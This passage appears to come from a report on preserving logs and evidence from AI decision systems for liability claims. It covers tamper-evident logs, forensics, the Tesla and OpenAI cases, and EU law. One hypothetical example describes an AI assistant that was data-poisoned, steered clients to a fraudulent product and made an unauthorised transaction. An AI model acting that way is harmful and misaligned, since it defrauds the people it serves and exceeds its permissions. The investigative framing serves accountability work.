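| Scanned documents | 2 megabytes | 2 terabytes | €480 |
| Probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens | 300 kilobytes | 300 gigabytes | €72 |
| Probabilities of all 100,000 tokens | 500 megabytes | 500 terabytes | €120,000 |

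Everything except the full set of probabilities would cost about €6,000 to store for ten years, which is twice the average loss of one refused applicant. Backup copies would multiply that figure, and the staff who secure and search the records would probably cost far more than the storage. Keeping the model is also cheaper than keeping all its probabilities. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would cost €240 a year to store, although rerunning it would need suitable computers.

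The better argument for recording less is that it protects the people in the records. A million benefit files contain details of illnesses, debts and family disputes, and a thief who copied them could harm many more people than the faulty software did. European data-protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might attack a system just to trigger an incident report that reveals a competitor's secrets. They distinguish what an organisation keeps from what it discloses. Disclosing less would reduce the risk from reports, but a thief could still steal the stored records.

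Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period, and longer if an incident needs investigation or the agent does risky work, such as helping with financial decisions. They note that Anthropic deletes most inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange for no storage at all. Without these records, a full investigation may be impossible. Short retention periods can also end before an injury appears. A tenant might lose her flat three months after a refusal and not suspect the software until a newspaper reports the fault a year later.

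The agency should keep the full record of every decision that can deprive someone of an income or a home. Keeping full records of only a random sample would protect privacy better, and investigators could still estimate how often the system fails, but a 1% sample would include only about 240 of the 24,000 refused applicants. The rest would have to rely on group statistics, and if the refusal rates were the only statistics available, their claims would fail. For casual chatbot conversations, it may be a fair compromise to keep the exposure record for a long time and the text for a much shorter time, provided that users can ask the provider to keep a conversation that they think harmed them.

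## Keeping the records intact, private and open to inspection

In the invented benefits case, the agency would hold the log that could prove the claims against it, and its staff could edit that log before anyone asked to see it. A claimant needs a way to check the log without trusting the agency. She can't have a copy of the whole log, because it contains other people's private details.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

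Engineers detect changes with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one digit of the woman's recorded income would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code.

In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it, so changing one entry changes every later code. The agency could still change an entry and recalculate all the later codes in seconds, so it also has to send the latest code to an outside party at regular intervals, such as every hour. It can then secretly rewrite only the entries it has made since it last sent a code.

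A Merkle tree lets the agency prove that one entry belongs to a log without showing the others. The software combines the codes of neighbouring entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one code, the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, someone who has the third entry can recalculate the root from three other codes: the fourth entry's, the combined code of the first two, and the combined code of the last four. Each doubling of the log adds only one code to the proof, so a log of a million entries (just under 2²⁰) needs 20 codes, which take up 640 bytes. Proofs for all 24,000 claimants would take up about 15 megabytes.

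A trusted timestamp is a dated signature that an outside service adds to the root. It proves that the log existed in that form by that date, but not that the agency wrote each entry at the time of the decision. If the root covering a March decision was first timestamped in June, the agency had three months to invent or edit the entry. The service should also publish the roots it receives. Otherwise the agency could show one version of its log to the claimant and another to a regulator.

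None of this proves that an entry was true. If version B misread a payslip, the log will preserve the wrong income, and if an engineer labelled version B as version A, the codes will protect the wrong label.

Omissions are also hard to detect, because the codes cover only what the software logged. The design by Sardianos and colleagues numbers the entries in each channel, such as all tool calls, so a jump from 5092 to 5094 shows that one is missing. The recorder runs outside the AI agents' control and keeps its signing keys in protected hardware. But an action taken through an unmonitored channel leaves no gap in the numbers.

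Counts kept by another party can reveal some of these omissions. Suppose the provider billed the agency for 150,000 assessments and the agency's log contains 149,200. The adjudicator then knows that about 800 are missing, even if the log's numbering has no gaps.

### What to collect first after an incident

Once someone reports serious harm, the deployer should suspend automatic deletion and freeze the version of the system, its instructions and the data it reads. The deployer should also ask the provider at once to keep the model. Investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first, following an "order of volatility" that Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt from ordinary computer forensics.

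| Evidence, shortest-lived first | Chance of recovering it later |
|---|---|
| The model's working memory on the processor | Very low without equipment installed before the incident |
| The full text the model received | Good only if the software logged it |
| Messages and tool calls in transit | Good only if someone was recording the network |
| Memory of the server running the system | Possible in principle, but the tools are immature |
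| Logs of requests and responses | Usually good if logging was on |
| Documents the system searches | Good, but the copy shows them only as they are when someone makes it |
| An agent's saved actions and memory | Good if the software records them |
| The model itself | Good for the provider, poor for everyone else |
| Training data and its history | Usually good only for the original developer |

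If a claimant complains months later, most of the evidence in the first four rows is already gone unless the software copied it into a log. The order of the remaining rows is only a starting point. If the agency overwrites its income data every night but keeps its logs for six months, investigators should copy the income data first. A model is near the bottom of the table because its files don't change, but the provider may withdraw it next week.

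For each item, investigators should also start a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and whether anyone altered it. The first entry might record who copied the agency's income data, when, from which computer, and the hash of the copy. Everyone who later receives the copy recalculates the hash and signs for it. Experts work on duplicates and leave the original untouched. Because the record proves only what the data looked like when it was copied, an hour's delay in copying data that keeps changing can matter more than a missing signature.

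### Three investigators of the same event

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also distinguish three levels of access for investigators. White-box access includes the model and its training data. Grey-box access includes the deployed system's logs, instructions, stored documents and tool records. Black-box access includes only the system's inputs and outputs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply these levels to their hypothetical financial adviser, whose AI assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually made an unauthorised transaction. The provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to planted examples in the data used to adapt the model, a conclusion they rate as high confidence. The adviser's firm has grey-box access. It finds that a suspicious stored document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the safety checks on transactions ran as configured, which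 supports a medium-confidence account of what happened in its systems. The regulator has black-box access. It can show a pattern of harmful advice by studying a substitute model, but it can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in what the model read. The provider has also updated the model by then, so the regulator's conclusion is low confidence.

These confidence ratings don't account for motive. A provider that blames planted data is claiming to be the victim of an attack, and nobody else can check the claim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate and hard to reproduce independently. An adjudicator could reasonably trust the firm's medium-confidence finding more than the provider's high-confidence one, at least until a neutral expert has also had white-box access. The scheme is also untested on real investigations.

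Model version attestation, as the paper calls it, would strengthen a regulator's position by providing a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and data that produced it. The provider could attach a signed model identifier to every response. The signature would stop the provider from later naming a different version, but proving that the named model ran would take special hardware or an inspection.

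### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he had been using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car's computer packed its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla moments after the crash. Once Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

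The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The file was on Tesla's servers throughout. According to Tesla's account, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the company searched its indexes under two identifiers, found no snapshot under either, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

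In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, refused because switching it on could have destroyed the evidence. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that starting the computer sets off automatic processes, including software updates. The hacker instead searched a forensic copy of the computer's contents, and within minutes he found the snapshot and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

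The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to delete it. An Autopilot engineer's testimony suggested that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing the data.

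Both sides then relied on the recovered data at trial. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through where the couple stood. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla said the video proved that he would have had time to react if he had been watching. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning at that point might have come too late. The plaintiffs also said that other recovered logs would show the radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away, which would have allowed nearly four seconds. A claim about a missing warning can therefore depend on which sensor's records survive.

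In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, and its share of the damages was $243 million, most of it punitive. Tesla argued afterwards that the dispute over the data was irrelevant to the case. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in July.

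The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept a computer that held a receipt for the upload. Without that receipt, they could hardly have disproved Tesla's statement that the car had sent nothing. Future plaintiffs may not be able to do the same, since the hacker says Tesla has restricted access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a car that crashed today. Providers could issue such receipts routinely. In the benefits case, each refusal letter could include the code for its log entry, so other people would hold 24,000 receipts.

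### Deleted chats and the *New York Times* lawsuit

A duty to preserve evidence can expose people who have nothing to do with a dispute. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. The order covered consumer accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise accounts or those of business customers whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out storage.

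District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October Judge Wang approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's general duty to save chats as of 26 September, although the chats it had already saved remained available for the lawsuit. The publishers separately won access to a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein confirmed that decision in January 2026.

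OpenAI therefore had to keep conversations that people had tried to delete for about four months, though almost none of those people were connected to the lawsuit. A random sample would have been enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles. A sample of 20 million chats would contain about 20 examples of something that happens once in a million chats.

An adjudicator hearing injury claims should order the provider to preserve known claimants' accounts in full, because a sample would probably miss them. The provider should also have to preserve a random sample of everyone else's chats to establish rates. An order to preserve everything is easier to justify when a defect has just come to light and nobody knows yet whom it harmed, but that order should have an end date.

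### Limiting who sees the records

Removing names does not make a chat or a benefit file anonymous, because people describe their jobs, towns and illnesses. Encrypting each person's record with its own key protects it better. The agency can then delete one record everywhere, including from old backups, by destroying its key. To stop the agency from reading encrypted files at will, an engineer can split each key into three parts, any two of which will open the file. The agency, a court and a claimants' organisation might hold one part each. The weakness is that the agency could keep a copy made before encryption.

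The codes in a tamper-evident log can also leak information. If an agency had a million files and each entry contained only a file number and the word "refused" or "approved", there would be only two million possible entries. A thief could calculate the codes for all of them in seconds and see which ones matched those in the log. Adding a long random number to each entry before calculating its code prevents this. Once the agency has deleted the entry and its random number, the remaining code can't be used to work out what the entry said.

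Sardianos and colleagues would therefore keep the codes for years after the organisation deletes the contents. A claimant could then still prove that her entry was genuine, but only if she had saved an exact copy of it, including its random number.

When a dispute begins, a neutral expert can answer narrow questions without giving either side the files. The adjudicator might ask how many of the 24,000 refused applicants had payslips that version B misread. The parties can't easily challenge the answer, so their own experts may also need to see the evidence. In software lawsuits, these experts often examine the evidence in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, under rules against copying. For an AI system, the room also needs enough computing power to run the model.

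These measures protect a provider's trade secrets as well as personal data, so there is much less justification for refusing access altogether. A secure room costs too much for a single benefit claim, but thousands of claimants can share the same room.

### How record-keeping changes behaviour

Logging what people do can change their behaviour. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisations rearrange their work to produce the records others demand. In its survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the change positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

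A tamper-evident log would expose that trick, because both sets of changes would remain in it, but it would not expose a false entry that nobody later reversed. In the benefits case, the log shows that a caseworker had the woman's file open for nine seconds. If caseworkers learn that adjudicators look at this figure, some will leave files open without reading them, and the figure will no longer be a reliable sign of how long they spent on a case. Chappidi and colleagues give a similar example, in which employers began counting office visits and some employees came in just long enough to swipe their cards.

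The records can also burden staff. Forty-seven respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve employees' performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Organisations may also collect too much in case it is useful, which exposes the people in the files. The respondents came from an online panel, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The survey also covered records kept for any purpose, mostly for the organisations' own use. Even so, a deployer could reduce the incentive to cheat by barring managers from using the claims log to rate individual caseworkers, except when investigating a particular harm.

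### Who should hold the log

The provider understands its system best and already has the model, but the claim is often against it, which gives it a reason to lose damaging entries. It may also know little about what happened after its software produced a score. The deployer has a fuller record of each decision, including the caseworker's part in it, but has the same reason to lose damaging entries. If the deployer is a small public agency, it may also lack the skills to keep the records safe.

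A regulator can usually compel both companies to cooperate and has no money at stake in the claim. But if it collected every deployer's logs, the collection would be a major target for thieves. In the benefits case, one part of the state would also be holding evidence against another. An independent custodian avoids that conflict, but it can store only what the others send.

Dividing the record among several holders works better than giving it all to one. The agency could keep the encrypted files, the provider could keep its models and its own logs, and an independent custodian could hold the codes and one part of the key. The custodian would store very little data, since one 32-byte root every hour comes to about 280 kilobytes a year. The regulator would need the right to inspect the records but would not need its own copy.

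Sardianos and colleagues argue for a similar division because a dishonest recorder's omissions become visible only when they conflict with records kept by another organisation. Their full design, which also monitors every message between agents, may need too many resources for a busy system, and they have not tested its overhead. A deployer could start by sending codes to a custodian, which needs few resources.

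The custodian's independence depends on who appoints and pays it. If the provider chose the custodian, it could replace one that repeatedly reported gaps in the records. A regulator could instead appoint the custodian and charge all providers for the service, so that no single company could dismiss it.

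## Legal duties to keep records, and what follows when they are missing

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require logs to be made and kept for "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for a benefit. The agency in the invented case would therefore have to keep logs once the requirement takes effect, though perhaps only for a short time.

### What the AI Act requires

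These are the main record duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring:

| Duty | Who has it | Minimum | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events (Article 12) | Provider | No fixed content, except for remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
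| Keep the technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people that the system helps to decide about them (Article 26) | Deployer | No set form | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |

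The EU AI Act's logging duty, set out in full on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release, and monitor its operation. Supporting compensation claims is not a listed purpose. The Act specifies a log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

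The agency could therefore argue that it complies without recording how old the woman's income data was or how long the caseworker had her file open. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss failures in how people and software share the work, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised.

A provider may also lack the information it needs. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a compliance checklist for recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the software has to meet the Act's requirements, but it may have difficulty getting the technical details from the model's developer. The Act will require such companies to agree in writing on information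 and technical access, and amendments passed in July 2026 allow fines for breaching that duty.

Deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Data-protection law can shorten the period. If the 24,000 refusals in the benefits case were spread evenly over a year and a newspaper exposed the fault on the last day, an agency that deleted each log after six months would still have logs of 12,000 refusals. If the newspaper exposed the fault six months later, the agency would have no logs of the refusals.

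The ten-year rule does not fill this gap. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows, it covers technical documentation, quality-management records and certificates. The provider must make these available to national authorities, not to claimants. They can show how the provider built and tested version B, but not what version B did with the woman's file.

### Postponed duties and a right that already applies

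*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. Two logging standards, the European prEN 18229-1 and the international ISO/IEC 24970, were still drafts in June 2026.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules generally apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but a private lender's unchanged system has no deadline. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, so an agency could install one in 2028 and have no duty under the Act before August 2030 to keep its logs. Most providers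 change their systems too often to benefit from the exemption for long. If the agency switched from version A to version B after December 2027, the parties might dispute whether the change was significant, and they would need good version records to settle it.

Mahale points out that the right to an explanation took effect in August 2026 as planned, but the logs and documentation that could support an explanation are not due until December 2027. The agency could truthfully tell the woman that the system scored her 41, that the cut-off was 50 and that a caseworker agreed, and she still would not learn that her income record was two years old. She might not know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell her that an AI system was involved also starts in December 2027.

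The right to an explanation has other limits. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not give her access to the log. A deployer might also argue that the right does not yet apply to any system, because the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. That reading would defeat the purpose of leaving the right's start date unchanged, but a court has to decide whether it is correct.

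Data-protection law may help her sooner. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court had ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A caseworker who approved a refusal after nine seconds probably relied on the software just as heavily.

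The Act protects evidence of causation most clearly in its incident rules. A provider must report a serious incident once it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadline as 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the provider may alter the system in this way once it has told them, and the rule doesn't expressly stop routine deletion of logs.

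Reports go to market surveillance authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through those authorities, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could use this power to investigate version B, but the woman can't use it herself.

### The new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people a way to obtain evidence. It extends product liability to software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took proper care.

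EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market on or after that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

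The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that property damage is now covered whatever the amount. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability on their own.

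The 24,000 benefits claimants therefore could not use it to recover their missed payments, but it does cover the type of harm alleged by a family that blames a chatbot for a suicide. The defendant also has to be the manufacturer or another company in the supply chain, so an agency that only uses the software is not liable. However, according to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer.

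Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls this the directive's most significant innovation. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it would otherwise be a million lines of log. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents.

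The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 allows several presumptions, all of them rebuttable:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
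| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant has shown that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

Withholding a log therefore directly creates only a presumption of defect. The claimant then has to show that her damage is typical of the defect. That would be fairly easy for a patient whose tumour was missed by scanning software, but much harder for the parents of a teenager who died by suicide.

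A company has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so a company that never made a log, or lawfully deleted it, has none to disclose. The second presumption may help here, because the directive's introductory recitals apply it to products that lack the means of logging required by law. That already matters for automated vehicles, which have to store driving data, but the AI Act's logging duty won't apply for another year. The presumption may not cover a product whose log someone deleted.

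How much the last presumption adds depends on what "likely" means. If it means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in countries such as Ireland, where that is already the ordinary civil standard. It would add more in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. The National Law Review quotes the condition that proof be "excessively difficult", and Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording. The EU's highest court may have to decide whether they can use it.

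### Record duties in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12. Its record-keeping duties come from the rules for each industry and apply whether or not a company uses AI. Lenders, for example, must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit and keep records of most consumer applications for 25 months. Federal employment rules generally require private employers to keep personnel and hiring records for one year.

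Some US states require more. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which is eight times the AI Act's minimum. A rejected job applicant in California may therefore be more likely to find the relevant record than one in France.

### When missing records count against the defendant

Courts have long drawn conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce them, the judge told the jurors to assume the stones were of the finest quality.

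In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed a similar rule for digital technology. Producers would have to build in logging where it was proportionate and the information was typically essential for finding out whether a risk had materialised. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume what the log should have proved. An operator who had to pay because the product could not keep logs could recover the money from the producer.

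Under this rule, the adjudicator presumes only what the missing record could have shown. If the agency lost the record of which version assessed the woman, the adjudicator would presume that version B did. If it lost the file needed for a replay, the adjudicator would presume that version A would have approved her. Neither missing record would prove that she lost the flat because of the refusal.

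The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, contained a weaker version. According to its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)496* (2022), the AI Act gives injured people no right to see the records it requires. Under the proposal, a person with a plausible claim could have asked a court, before suing, to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system if the company had refused her request for it. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

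A separate presumption would have linked the defendant's fault to the system's output, but only if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced that output. A failure to file documents would not have met that condition. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to her injury. The proposal also excluded cases in which the system only advised a person who then made the decision. In the benefits case, the agency could have invoked that exclusion by pointing to the caseworker's approval, even if the caseworker had only glanced at the file.

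The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The product liability directive is now the main EU law under which a failure to disclose AI records can count against a company. It is narrower than the 2019 proposal because it presumes that the product was defective, rather than presuming the facts that the record would have shown, and it does not cover most of the harm caused by unfair decisions.

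American federal courts consider why records are missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic records for a lawsuit, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge can instruct jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge found that Tesla had acted negligently but not deliberately. If the hacker had never recovered the crash data, that finding would not have allowed the judge to give that instruction.

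The duty to preserve evidence starts only when a party should expect a lawsuit. A chatbot company that deletes a conversation after 30 days, before anyone complains, has usually done nothing wrong under Rule 37(e), even if the conversation was the only evidence.

Some American legal scholars propose that judges presume a malfunction, even when no records are missing, whenever an AI system is advanced, opaque and used for consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut this by explaining how the system reached its decision. This puts the duty to explain on the party best able to do it. But the proposal goes too far in treating opacity as a sign of malfunction, since an opaque system can make good decisions. It also would not show which of the 24,000 refusals the change of version had caused.

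### Innocent losses, small firms and keeping too much

If missing records create a presumption of causation, a careful defendant can have to pay compensation because its records were lost in a fire or a supplier's bankruptcy. Suppose the agency has lost 2,000 of the 24,000 files at random. The change of version would have harmed about 750 of those 2,000 claimants. If the average loss is €3,000 and the adjudicator presumes causation for all 2,000, the agency pays €6 million, of which about €3.75 million goes to people the change did not harm.

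The proportional award suggested earlier for missing files would avoid this. At €1,125 each, the total would be €2.25 million, the same as the harm. But an agency could still profit by deleting the file of someone it would otherwise have to pay in full, because this would replace a €3,000 award with one of €1,125. A sensible rule would therefore use proportional awards when the defendant proves that the loss was accidental and unrelated to the content of the files, and presume causation otherwise. The defendant should have to prove this because it knows how the files went missing.

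Even then, the claimant should have to show by other means that she had some contact with the system. Otherwise a company that lost its user list could owe money to anyone who claimed to have been a user. A refusal letter, a bank payment or an email from the provider would usually be enough.

Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, expects stricter evidence rules to help raise costs for manufacturers, especially makers of components, according to its statement on the bill to implement the product liability directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Germany's chambers of commerce made procedural fairness a main point of their comments on the bill's disclosure rules, in the DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The expense comes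 less from storing records, which is cheap, than from searching them, removing other people's details and paying lawyers to review them.

A small deployer may also be unable to record what happens inside a supplier's model. The expert group would let the operator recover its payment from the producer, which is fair but of little use if the producer is bankrupt or abroad. Limiting the presumption to records the law required that particular company to keep would protect small firms better.

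The same limit would discourage companies from keeping too much. If any missing record could count against a company, its lawyers would tell it to keep everything indefinitely, including the files of people who never made a claim. If the law specified which records to keep and for how long, the company could safely delete the rest.

It is difficult to decide how long companies should have to keep logs. If they could safely delete them after six months, the presumption would be useless to anyone who discovered an injury later. Under the product liability directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims can generally arise until ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some slow-developing injuries. Keeping every full record that long would be hard to justify. A better compromise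 would be to keep the exposure record for ten years, and the full file for at least three years if the decision took away someone's income or home.

### The English presumption that computers work

In English criminal cases, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which favours the computer's owner. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing that requirement because it was hard to meet for complex systems and most computer errors were thought to be obvious or to come from bad data entry. Parliament abolished it, and the older common-law presumption applied again.

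The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases involving Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

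A defendant could rebut the presumption by producing evidence that Horizon might be unreliable, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Lawyers for Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, but she went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Civil defendants had the same trouble. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 without a lawyer, lost in 2007 and had to pay about £321,000 in costs.

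The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Court of Appeal focused on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. With full disclosure, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption. But because of the presumption, a prosecutor who disclosed nothing could still rely on the computer evidence.

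The presumption suits AI systems even less well than accounting software. A branch's accounts either add up or they don't, so it is at least clear what a working system should produce. Version B could run exactly as its engineers designed it and still refuse people who qualify, and a language model can give different answers to the same question while working normally. Presuming that such a system was "working properly" therefore does little to show whether a particular output was right.

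In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry distinguished software-generated evidence from routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, for which requiring proof of reliability each time could slow ordinary trials. The call closed in April 2025 and did not commit the government to a particular replacement.

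A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had already suggested a middle course in 2020. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known errors, its security problems and how its owner managed changes to it. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those records raised doubts. A well-run organisation should already have most of these records, so disclosing them would take little extra work. If an organisation could not produce them, the court would have a reason to doubt that its system was reliable.
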